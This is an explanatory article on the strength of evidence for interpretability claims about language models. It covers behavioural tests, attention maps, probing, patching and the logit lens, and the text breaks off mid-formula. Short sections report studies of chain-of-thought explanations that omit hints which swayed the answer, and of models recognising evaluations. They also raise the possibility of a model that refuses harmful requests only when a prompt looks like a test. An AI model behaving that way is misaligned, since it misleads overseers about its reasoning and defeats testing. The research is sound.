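# Ranking the evidence for interpretability claims, from behavioural tests to path patching

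## What interpretability claims assert and what counts as evidence

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network has learned and how it turns an input into an output. Engineers design the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs are good. Nobody designs the finished weights or writes down what they do, so researchers have to work it out afterwards.

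Interpretability researchers make claims about what happens inside a language model, such as that a certain layer holds the subject of the sentence or that a certain component copies names. Some of these claims rest on an experiment whose result would have been very unlikely if the claim were false, while others rest on a suggestive picture. To tell them apart, a reader needs some knowledge of how a language model works and a clear understanding of exactly what each claim asserts.

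### The parts of a transformer

ChatGPT, Claude and most other current assistants run on transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer language model takes text as input and scores every possible next token. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in terms that much of the later interpretability work follows. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream itself does no processing. In a small model, it is a vector of some hundreds of numbers.

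Each layer has two parts. The attention layer comes first and consists of several attention heads working side by side. A head moves information between token positions. At position i its output is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, the attention weights aᵢⱼ set how much the head takes from each position, and W is a matrix, fixed after training, that determines what the head copies and in what form. The sum runs only over the current position and earlier ones, so nothing flows backwards from later words. The MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") follows. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back in, and it does this at each position separately. Only heads carry anything from one word to another.

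After the last layer, an output layer converts the stream at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum and the output layer is a matrix multiplication, the logits split into separate contributions, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show:

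logits = (sum of head outputs + sum of MLP outputs + original token vector) × output matrix

A rescaling step just before the output layer complicates this slightly, but researchers can treat the rescaling as a constant for any one input. The split lets them measure how much a single head directly raises the score of a single word. This measurement leaves out the head's indirect effects on the score, which come from changing what later layers compute.

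Researchers can inspect everything in this description. A neuroscientist has to infer most of what happens in a brain, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the internal states of an artificial network are readily available to observe and intervene on. *Penzai + Treescope* (2024) describes TransformerLens, a widely known library in which users attach small functions that read or modify activations, the numbers a part of the network produces on a given input. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents a library that exposes the input and output of each module while the model runs. A researcher can run GPT-2 on a sentence up to its eighth layer, replace one head's output with zeros or with its output on another sentence, and then run the remaining layers. All of this requires access to the weights, which companies often don't give when they offer a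 model only through a chat window or a programming interface. The field also needs interpretability methods because reading an activation doesn't reveal what it means.

### Mary, John and the drink

One task performed by GPT-2 small can illustrate most of the argument about evidence. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and called it indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the person who receives something. GPT-2 small, from 2019, is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 heads each, 144 in all. The task suits close study because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left.

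Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Their main measure is the logit difference, the score of the correct name minus the score of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the correct name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Under the softmax, a difference in logits becomes a ratio of probabilities, so 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, with the other half spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The logit difference is meant to exclude that other half, so that it measures which name comes next separately from whether a name comes next.

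Reported accuracy depends on the measure used. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), one of many later studies to reuse the task, reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. The two figures need not conflict, because it is easier for the correct name to score higher than one other name than to score higher than every other token.

### Four claims about one sentence

A researcher might claim that GPT-2 small does the task. This claim concerns only inputs and outputs, but it is still easy to get wrong. "Mary" is the first name in the sentence, so a model that always repeated the first name would get this prompt right without doing the task. Wang and colleagues therefore used templates with the names in either order. The evidence also supports the claim only for the kinds of prompts tested. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the recipient again, such as "Mary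 had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time.

Another claim is that a name's role, giver or recipient, is decodable at some layer. To test this, a researcher would record activations on many such sentences and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the role from them. The architecture limits where this could succeed. At the first "John", the model has not yet processed the second, so nothing there can mark John as the giver. The information could be present from the second "John" onwards. If the probe does well on new sentences, a classifier can extract the information from the activations. This does not show whether GPT-2 itself ever extracts it, because training a probe does not change the model's own computation.

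To claim that the model uses a certain head is to claim that changing what the head contributes would change the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". This is a causal claim about the inside of the network, but it leaves open what the head contributes and to which parts of the network.

The most specific claim is that one head passes a certain signal to another. Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 heads and claim that four of them, in the second half of the network, steer later heads away from "John". Showing that those four heads affect the answer would not be enough to support this claim, because they might do so by some route other than through the later heads.

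The strength of evidence depends on which of these claims it is meant to support, so a method that ranks high in general can still be the wrong one for a particular claim. Testing GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts provides about the strongest evidence possible that it prefers the right name on sentences of this form, but almost no evidence about what one head sends to another. An elaborate intervention on a few hundred sentences may identify a connection between two heads while adding almost nothing to our knowledge of how often the model succeeds.

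### Seeing, doing and imagining

The usual terms for the gap between these claims come from the study of causation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into a three-level hierarchy, often pictured as the rungs of a ladder. He gives everyday examples in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018).

Association, the lowest rung, covers what one can learn from observation alone. Sales records, for example, are enough to show that shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Pearl writes association as P(y | x), the probability of y given that one has observed x.

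Intervention concerns what happens when somebody acts, such as how customers will respond if a shop doubles its price. The notation is P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone set x rather than just observed it. Old sales records are not enough to settle how customers will respond, even if the price was once that high, because whatever raised it then may also have changed how customers behaved.

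A counterfactual describes how a single past case would have gone if something had been different. Suppose someone took an aspirin and their headache stopped. The counterfactual question is whether it would have stopped without the aspirin. A drug trial measures the effect of aspirin across a group of people, but nobody can rerun that one case without the pill. The probability of a counterfactual is written P(yₓ | x′, y′), meaning the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred.

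Evidence from one rung can be used to answer questions on that rung and the rungs below it, but not on higher rungs, so no amount of passive observation can substitute for an experiment.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to language models, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If certain activations predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, that supports a causal claim about the prompts tested, but it does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for a new kind of attack. The counterfactual question is what internal change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt with which it wrongly complied. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt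 with a single number altered, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. There is some dispute about how far up the ladder this moves such experiments.

The mismatch between evidence and wording seems to be common. Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the rung of each experiment with the rung its description implied. In roughly half the cases, the wording could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They call these potential gaps, and the caution is fair. Specialists may use a verb such as "encodes" only out of habit, but it sounds causal to outsiders, who cannot tell which sense the writer meant.

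### Five tiers of evidence

Most of the evidence for claims like those about Mary and John falls into five tiers.

| Tier | What the researcher manipulates | What the researcher measures | Strongest claim it is usually taken to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | The input | The output | The model does the task on inputs like those tested |
| Descriptive view (attention map, logit lens) | Nothing inside the model | Attention weights, or the words an intermediate activation favours when it goes straight to the output layer | A component's activity fits a proposed role |
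| Probing | Nothing inside the model; a separate classifier learns from its activations | The classifier's accuracy on new inputs | A property is decodable at that layer |
| Activation patching | An activation, replaced with its value from another run | The change in output, often in logit difference | The model uses that component for the task |
| Path patching | The effect of one component along chosen connections only | The change in output | One component acts on the output through another |

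The table does not map neatly onto Pearl's rungs. Attention maps, the logit lens and probes are all associational, and both kinds of patching are interventions, so the ladder alone does not justify ranking probing above attention maps or path patching above activation patching. Behavioural tests fit worst, because swapping one name in a prompt and watching the answer change is an experiment on the input. In their survey of causal methods, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) count interventions on both inputs and model parts as causal.

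Interpretability has no official ranking of evidence. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) cites medicine's GRADE framework, which rates the certainty of clinical evidence, as a precedent for what the field still lacks. The paper describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study showed that both were partly right, and that their methods differed too much for the two to be compared.

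Several similar orderings exist. Barez and colleagues describe a spectrum from correlational to causal. Behavioural evaluation establishes what a model does, probing and related methods locate where information resides, and mechanistic analysis, which includes activation patching and path patching, shows how the computation produces the behaviour. In their comparison, path patching localises more finely than activation patching but needs more compute, so the two differ more in resolution than in strength. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) instead judges methods by whether their results are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction. Attention fails all three criteria. Probing passes on reproducibility and gets a "maybe" on the other two, so it still ranks above attention, though for different reasons. Ferrando and colleagues sort methods by purpose rather than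 ranking them, separating those that locate the parts responsible for a prediction from those that decode the information stored in these parts.

The order of the tiers also reflects history, because researchers adopted each later tier largely after someone had shown a weakness in an earlier one. Behavioural tests cannot distinguish two models that give the same answers by different means. Attention maps seemed to show those means directly, until critics questioned whether attention weights explain a model's output. Probes provided measurements, but the early studies lacked consistent baselines and often left their causal claims untested. Mueller and colleagues think these problems likely pushed researchers towards interventions. Activation patching is one such intervention, but it combines the effects of all the routes by which a component can affect the output. Wang and colleagues designed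 path patching to separate a head's direct effect from the effect that passes through other heads.

The methods developed in a less orderly way than this sequence suggests. Researchers were training probes on language representations by 2015, two years before the transformer appeared, and probing took off later in the decade partly because the new models performed so well and researchers could not explain why. Researchers also kept using the older methods after their weaknesses became known. Behavioural evaluation remains the default way to assess a model, and Barez and colleagues still list probes among the field's most widely used tools.

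## Behavioural tests of inputs and outputs, 2016 onwards

The most familiar behavioural test is a benchmark, which scores a model on a random sample of text much like its training text. Most of this text is easy enough that a model can score well by following a crude rule. From 2016 onwards, researchers increasingly built tests around inputs where the crude rule and the correct rule give different answers.

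### Agreement between subject and verb

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Linguists call "cabinet" an attractor, meaning a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number. A model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would fail on this sentence, even though it would get most English sentences right.

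*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tested an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and was a leading design for language before the transformer. The network was given a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and had to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. After training on about 121,500 sentences, it was wrong on only 0.83% of 1.21 million others. This low error rate is weak evidence that it had learned grammar, because a second network given only the common nouns was wrong on only 4.2%. The difference was much larger on rare, hard sentences with four attractors, which are nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number. On these, the full network's error rate rose to 17.6%, while noun-only networks reached as much as 84%.

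Linzen and colleagues also tested language models, which train only on predicting the next word, by comparing the probabilities of two verb forms after the same opening words. "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is" form a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one controlled respect. Topic, length and all the other words are the same, so they can't explain why a model prefers one version. A general preference for "is" could, so a good test set includes both singular and plural subjects. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) describes a later version of the method, targeted syntactic evaluation, which generates the openings from grammatical templates and counts an item as correct if the right verb form scores higher.

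The language models did badly. A Google model with over a billion parameters, among the best of its time, had an error rate of 28.5% on sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone does not teach a network this kind of grammar. Within two years, that conclusion looked wrong. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) reports that Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTMs on next-word prediction alone and got high agreement accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. The 2016 test had correctly measured the models it was run on, but their failure was weak evidence about what other models could learn from the same kind of training.

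### Right answers from the wrong rule

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, such as whether "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model might get this example right by analysing the grammar, or by answering yes whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. The standard training set for the task, MNLI, rewards that shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training examples that fit it and only 261 that contradict it.

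Their test set, HANS, targets this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. For each shortcut, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from every template. They chose nouns that made sense with the verbs, and verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training set in the relevant constructions. Otherwise a model might have failed because a sentence was absurd or a verb was unfamiliar.

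The best model tested was BERT, a transformer trained further on MNLI. It scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, it scored at least 95% in each category where the shortcut was right. In the categories where the shortcut was wrong, it scored between 4% and 16%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Within those categories, it scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and did about equally well whichever answer was correct, so the difficulty of the sentences does not explain the gap in BERT's scores.

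These scores show that BERT did not reach 84% by applying valid rules of inference. They do not prove that it used the shortcut, and McCoy and colleagues say only that its behaviour was consistent with doing so. A model that used only word overlap would have scored zero on every contradicting template. BERT got 39% on one of them, where the first sentence had two nouns joined by "and", so whatever rule it followed was messier than the one HANS was built to detect.

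Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data raised BERT's score on HANS to 100%. BERT may have learned more about grammar, or it may have become familiar with the templates. When McCoy and colleagues left some constructions out of the extra training, BERT handled several of them well but scored 0% on passive sentences where the implication held. A targeted test set loses much of its value as evidence once a model has trained on similar items.

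### A checklist for testing

HANS tests one suspicion about one task, whereas CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, is a more general procedure adapted from software engineering. The tester lists abilities that the task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes tests for each. Some tests are simple cases with known answers. Others make a change that should not matter, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline, and check that the output stays the same. A third kind makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. The tester doesn't need correct answers for the last two kinds, only an expectation of how the outputs before and after the change should relate.

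Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on sentiment classifiers sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the classifiers' failure rates were 100%, 90.4% and 100% respectively. Changing a place name altered the Google system's prediction in 20.8% of cases. In a two-hour study with 18 participants, those who had the list of abilities and the templates found an average of 6.2 bugs they thought worth investigating, compared with 2.2 for those working unaided.

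Passing a behavioural test is weaker evidence than failing one. All three commercial systems correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues comment that this does not show that the systems are fair, only that they are not unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

### Rules that agree on every prompt

The task with Mary and John shows what behavioural evidence can establish. Suppose GPT-2 small follows one of three rules: output the first name, the name that occurs once, or whichever name does not come last.

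| Prompt | First name | Name that occurs once | Name that does not come last |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| The same prompt, but beginning "When John and Mary" | John | Mary | Mary |
| The second prompt, with "Mary was happy" inserted before "John gave" | John | No answer | Mary |

The first rule fails on the swapped prompt. GPT-2 small nearly always prefers the correct name in either order, so it cannot be following that rule. The other two rules agree on every standard prompt, because the giver's name is always both the repeated one and the last one. No number of standard prompts, including the 100,000 that Wang and colleagues ran, can therefore provide evidence for one of these rules over the other.

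A prompt like the one in the last row does separate them. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, generated 200 prompts of this kind. GPT-2 small still favoured Mary, with an average logit difference of 2.12, compared with 3.48 on standard prompts. They describe this as choosing the right name about 89% of the time, which is the logit difference converted to a probability. A model that could only look for a name occurring once would have no basis for preferring Mary.

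The rival rule, that the model just avoids the last name mentioned, does not fit well either. Under that rule, an extra mention of Mary should make no difference, but the logit difference fell, and a second extra mention lowered it to 1.23. The added length probably did not cause the drop. In a control by Wang and colleagues, the extra sentence mentioned John instead, and the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, far less often than after an extra mention of Mary. A model that weighs both repetition and recency would fit all of these results, but so would a number of other mechanisms, and the prompts tried so far are not enough to distinguish between them.

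Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general problem with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, a new kind of prompt can sometimes reveal a difference between two mechanisms that earlier prompts did not. But no behavioural test can distinguish mechanisms that give the same output on every possible prompt, however different they are inside.

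In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare a model that has seen the test questions in training to a student who found the answer key online. They treat memorisation as a null hypothesis to rule out, but they also argue that it cannot account for everything language models do.

The problem also arises with ordinary models and test sets. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples. On the subject-object swaps from HANS, their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Nobody could have predicted from the MNLI scores which copies would do better on the swaps. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models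 Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful copies as using syntactic features and the others as treating a sentence more like an unordered bag of words.

### An experiment on the input

Behavioural tests can support causal claims, because a controlled change of prompt is an intervention on the input. Millière and Buckner give a standard definition, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. A minimal pair of prompts that differ only in the order of the names can therefore show that the order affects the model's output.

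Changing one word of the input and comparing the outputs can show that the word affects the output, but not which part of the network is responsible. The effect of the change can spread to every later position, so thousands of internal numbers differ between the two runs, and any of them might account for the change in output.

Even the claim about the text depends on holding everything else fixed, which is difficult with language. Adding a sentence that mentions Mary also introduces other words and makes the prompt longer. This is why the control sentence about John matters, and why McCoy and colleagues chose their verbs so carefully.

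### What models write about their own reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. This text is output, produced token by token like the answer, rather than a direct view of the model's computation. Researchers need to test whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an early test from 2023 in which Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models' written explanations did not mention them.

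In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning instead of the question. They cut the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model short at different points and asked for an answer. Having the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the science questions, then, the model would usually have given the same answer without the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful, though there are more ways for it not to be.

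Most recent tests add a hint to a multiple-choice question, keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and count how often its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to Young. Models trained to reason at length still seem to acknowledge hints more often than others. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared them with the best of seven ordinary models for each type of cue and found that the reasoning models mentioned the cue more often overall, with large differences between types.

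Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. They also varied by kind of hint, and models acknowledged only 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency. A rougher count based on keywords found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, found that models almost never acknowledged an influence in the answer without also acknowledging it in the thinking text.

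Small differences between these rates mean little. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and two of the methods agreed barely more than expected by chance for one kind of hint.

Researchers also dispute what the rates measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a mention does not prove that the hint influenced the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint might cause one glaring error in the argument or introduce a slight bias that builds up over many steps, and proposes regenerating the reasoning from different points to find out which. This is a good objection to calling every explanation that omits the hint a fabrication. But if adding the hint changed the answer, an explanation that omits it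 is missing a cause. Such an explanation may still be useful for monitoring, because text can reveal dangerous intentions without fully describing the computation, an argument Young attributes to Baker and colleagues.

### When the model can recognise a test

Behavioural tests are usually meant to predict what a model will do in real use. Those predictions are less reliable if the model can tell a test from real use, and there is growing evidence that many models can. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier findings that Claude 3 Opus mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise evaluations of its alignment from transcripts and often identify their exact purpose.

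*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the residual streams of six models to distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. In every model, a probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen evaluation prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The threshold is modest, and the result shows only that the distinction is decodable. The probe might be picking up differences in style or subject between the two sets of prompts, but this would still be a concern because a model could respond to the same differences.

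Recognising a test does not by itself change what a model does. But the rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests when the prompt looks like a test" give the same results on every test that the model recognises, just as the two rules about names do on standard prompts. Running more tests that the model recognises will therefore not show which rule it follows. Prompts that the model cannot distinguish from real use might, as might records of real use.

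### Why internal evidence is no substitute

Such doubts are a reason to look inside the model, but a claim about outputs still needs evidence from outputs. Behavioural tests provide this evidence directly, without access to the weights. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the commercial classifiers through the paid interfaces that customers use. Some researchers would go further and judge interpretability methods mainly by their practical results.

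Internal evidence can make a model look better than it performs. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which a probe on BERT's activations recognised names and other entities with 96.7% accuracy. They tested a BERT fine-tuned to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. When they changed a name in one of the questions, so that the two no longer matched, the model failed 35.1% of the time. Fine-tuning might have damaged the information that the probe relied on, or the model might have kept it and not used it properly. Either way, users would have encountered failures that could not be predicted from the probe's accuracy.

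HANS produced a similar contrast. BERT had done well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a verb's subject from its object, yet it scored 0% on HANS examples that swapped the two. McCoy and colleagues think BERT most likely had the information but MNLI had not taught it how to use it for inference.

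## Attention maps, the logit lens and other descriptive views, 2017 onwards

In GPT-2 small, the residual stream at a single token is a list of 768 unlabelled numbers. Descriptive methods take a chosen text and display something readable from inside the model, such as the attention weight between two words or a ranked list of likely next tokens. They do not change the model's computation.

### What an attention map contains

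At every token position, an attention head multiplies the residual stream by two learned matrices to produce a query vector q and a key vector k. The weight that position i gives to position j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

where d is the number of entries in each vector and the sum runs over all the positions available to i. The product qᵢ · kⱼ is large when the query and the key point in similar directions. Dividing by the sum makes the weights from each position add up to 1. An attention map is a grid of these weights, with a row for each i and a column for each j. GPT-2 small yields 144 maps for every prompt, one per head.

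An attention map shows the weights the head actually used. Suppose that in the sentence about Mary and John, one head at the final "to" gives "Mary" a weight of 0.8. This doesn't establish that the head copies the name, because the map leaves out the matrix W, which determines what the head copies. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes much less than a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 5. The map also doesn't show whether the contribution raises the score of "Mary", lowers it, or only marks that a name occurred.

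An attention map also leaves out the rest of the network. Later layers can amplify or cancel the head's contribution, and other heads may carry the same name, in which case the model would still give the same answer without this head. After a few layers, the residual stream at the second "John" also contains information from earlier words, so a head that attends to that position is not necessarily reading the word "John".

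### Grammar in BERT's attention

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded the attention maps of all 144 heads in a standard version of BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Some patterns were simple. Four heads put more than half of their attention, on average, on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one.

Other heads tracked grammatical relations. Clark and colleagues treated each head as a classifier whose prediction for any word is the other word that receives the most weight, and checked the predictions against hand-annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. No head did well on grammar as a whole, but some did well on particular relations. One linked direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time, while the best fixed rule, "pick the word two places to the left", was right 40.0% of the time. Another linked words like "the"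 to their nouns 94.3% of the time, against 51.7% for a fixed rule. The comparison matters because a fixed rule can sometimes score almost as well as a head. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4% and "pick the next word" scored 70.2%.

These results show that the attention weights of certain heads correspond to grammatical relations, which nobody had trained BERT to mark. They suggest that BERT uses those heads to analyse sentences, but Clark and colleagues did not test this by disabling the heads.

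Clark and colleagues found that some of the largest attention weights in BERT had almost no effect on its output, so a large weight does not necessarily indicate importance. In layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention went to a separator token that marks the end of a passage, whereas an even spread would have given the separators about 1/64. They then calculated gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each weight would affect BERT's performance on its training task. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for the separator were very small. Clark and colleagues suspect that heads attend to the separator when their usual function does not apply. In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator.

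### The dispute of 2019

By 2019, many papers were highlighting the words with the highest attention weights as the reason for a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. Most of their models were simpler than a transformer. A bidirectional LSTM processed the text, a single attention layer took a weighted average of the LSTM's states, and a final layer turned that average into a prediction.

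If attention identifies the important words, it should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared it with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word in turn, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average agreement with gradients was 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and around 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. When they replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, agreement on IMDB rose to about 0.65. They think the LSTM causes the low agreement, because its state at each word can contain information from the entire text.

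Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping everything else fixed. In one negative review, the model had put most weight on "waste", but they found another set of weights that favoured "was" and left the prediction effectively unchanged. They searched systematically for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the output by no more than 0.01 in the classification tasks, and often got close to the largest difference possible. If two such different maps can accompany the same prediction, neither can be taken as *the* reason for it. The exceptions included hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words settle the diagnosis and moving attention away from them did change the output.

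Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention correctly ranks the inputs to the attention layer itself by importance, regardless of how earlier layers had processed the words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. In models that attended to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text, 84% to 90% of decisions stayed the same whether they removed the highest weight or a random one.

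Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights in ranked order until the decision changed, which should take fewer removals if the ranking is good. Ranking by attention often did better than a random order, but ranking by gradients did better still. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without such mixing, the two rankings did about equally well, which fits what Jain and Wallace had found.

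Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as free-standing numbers. In a real model, a trained component computes the weights and learns together with all the other parts. A separate search for each review may find weights that no trained model would produce. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

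Their experiments covered LSTM classifiers only. They forced some models to weight all words equally. On the newsgroup posts, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.942 to 0.934. Attention hardly matters on that task, so scrambling it unsurprisingly changes little. They also retrained models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies from that alone. It varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternatives Jain and Wallace found there less striking.

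Another experiment gave attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. If the weights carry information about which words matter, they should help that network too.

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
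| Taken from the LSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped on all four tasks, so they are not arbitrary. The weights in the last row come from models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to match the original predictions while attending to different words. These weights worked poorly as guides except on the anaemia task, where they had stayed closer to the original weights.

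But those models also supported the other side. On IMDB, one of them scored 0.906 with substantially different attention from the ordinary model, which scored 0.902. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that such alternatives exist, even under their stricter conditions, and said this should worry anyone who uses attention to find the one true explanation of a prediction. They also found the evidence on gradients and deleted words convincing.

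The remaining disagreement was largely about the word "explanation". An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to a person, without being faithful to what the model did. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention as a source of plausible explanations, and showed that it contains information about which words are useful. A claim that a model relied on a particular word requires a faithful explanation, and on faithfulness the two sides agreed more than their papers' titles suggest. Both sides made their case by changing weights or retraining models, and looking at more attention maps could not have settled the matter.

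### Attention in recent studies

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested, and notes that the early studies mostly used classifiers rather than models that generate text. A transformer has many layers of attention instead of one, so information has more routes that bypass any single head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments in which the heads with the highest average attention weights were often not the ones that mattered most when disabled.

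Attention can still be useful to measure. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) examined questions in which a user states a false belief and then asks whether they hold it. In all ten models tested, the average share of attention on the false claim was higher when the model answered wrongly. The difference was statistically significant in nine, and remained so after adjustment for the claim's length. This is a correlation, so attention to the claim might cause the errors, or harder questions might produce both the higher attention and the errors.

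In other cases, attention does not correlate with the behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied how models respond when told not to use a certain word. When the model was strongly inclined to use the word, attention to it averaged 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Average attention therefore did not distinguish the cases where the instruction worked from those where it didn't.

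### The logit lens

An attention map shows where a head drew information from, but not what that information was. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens as a way to examine the content. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the model's last steps to it, skipping the layers in between.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it from the fact that the residual stream is a running sum. If h is the stream at some layer, Norm is the final rescaling step and W_U is the output matrix, then

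model's logits = Norm(h + everything the later layers add) · W_U

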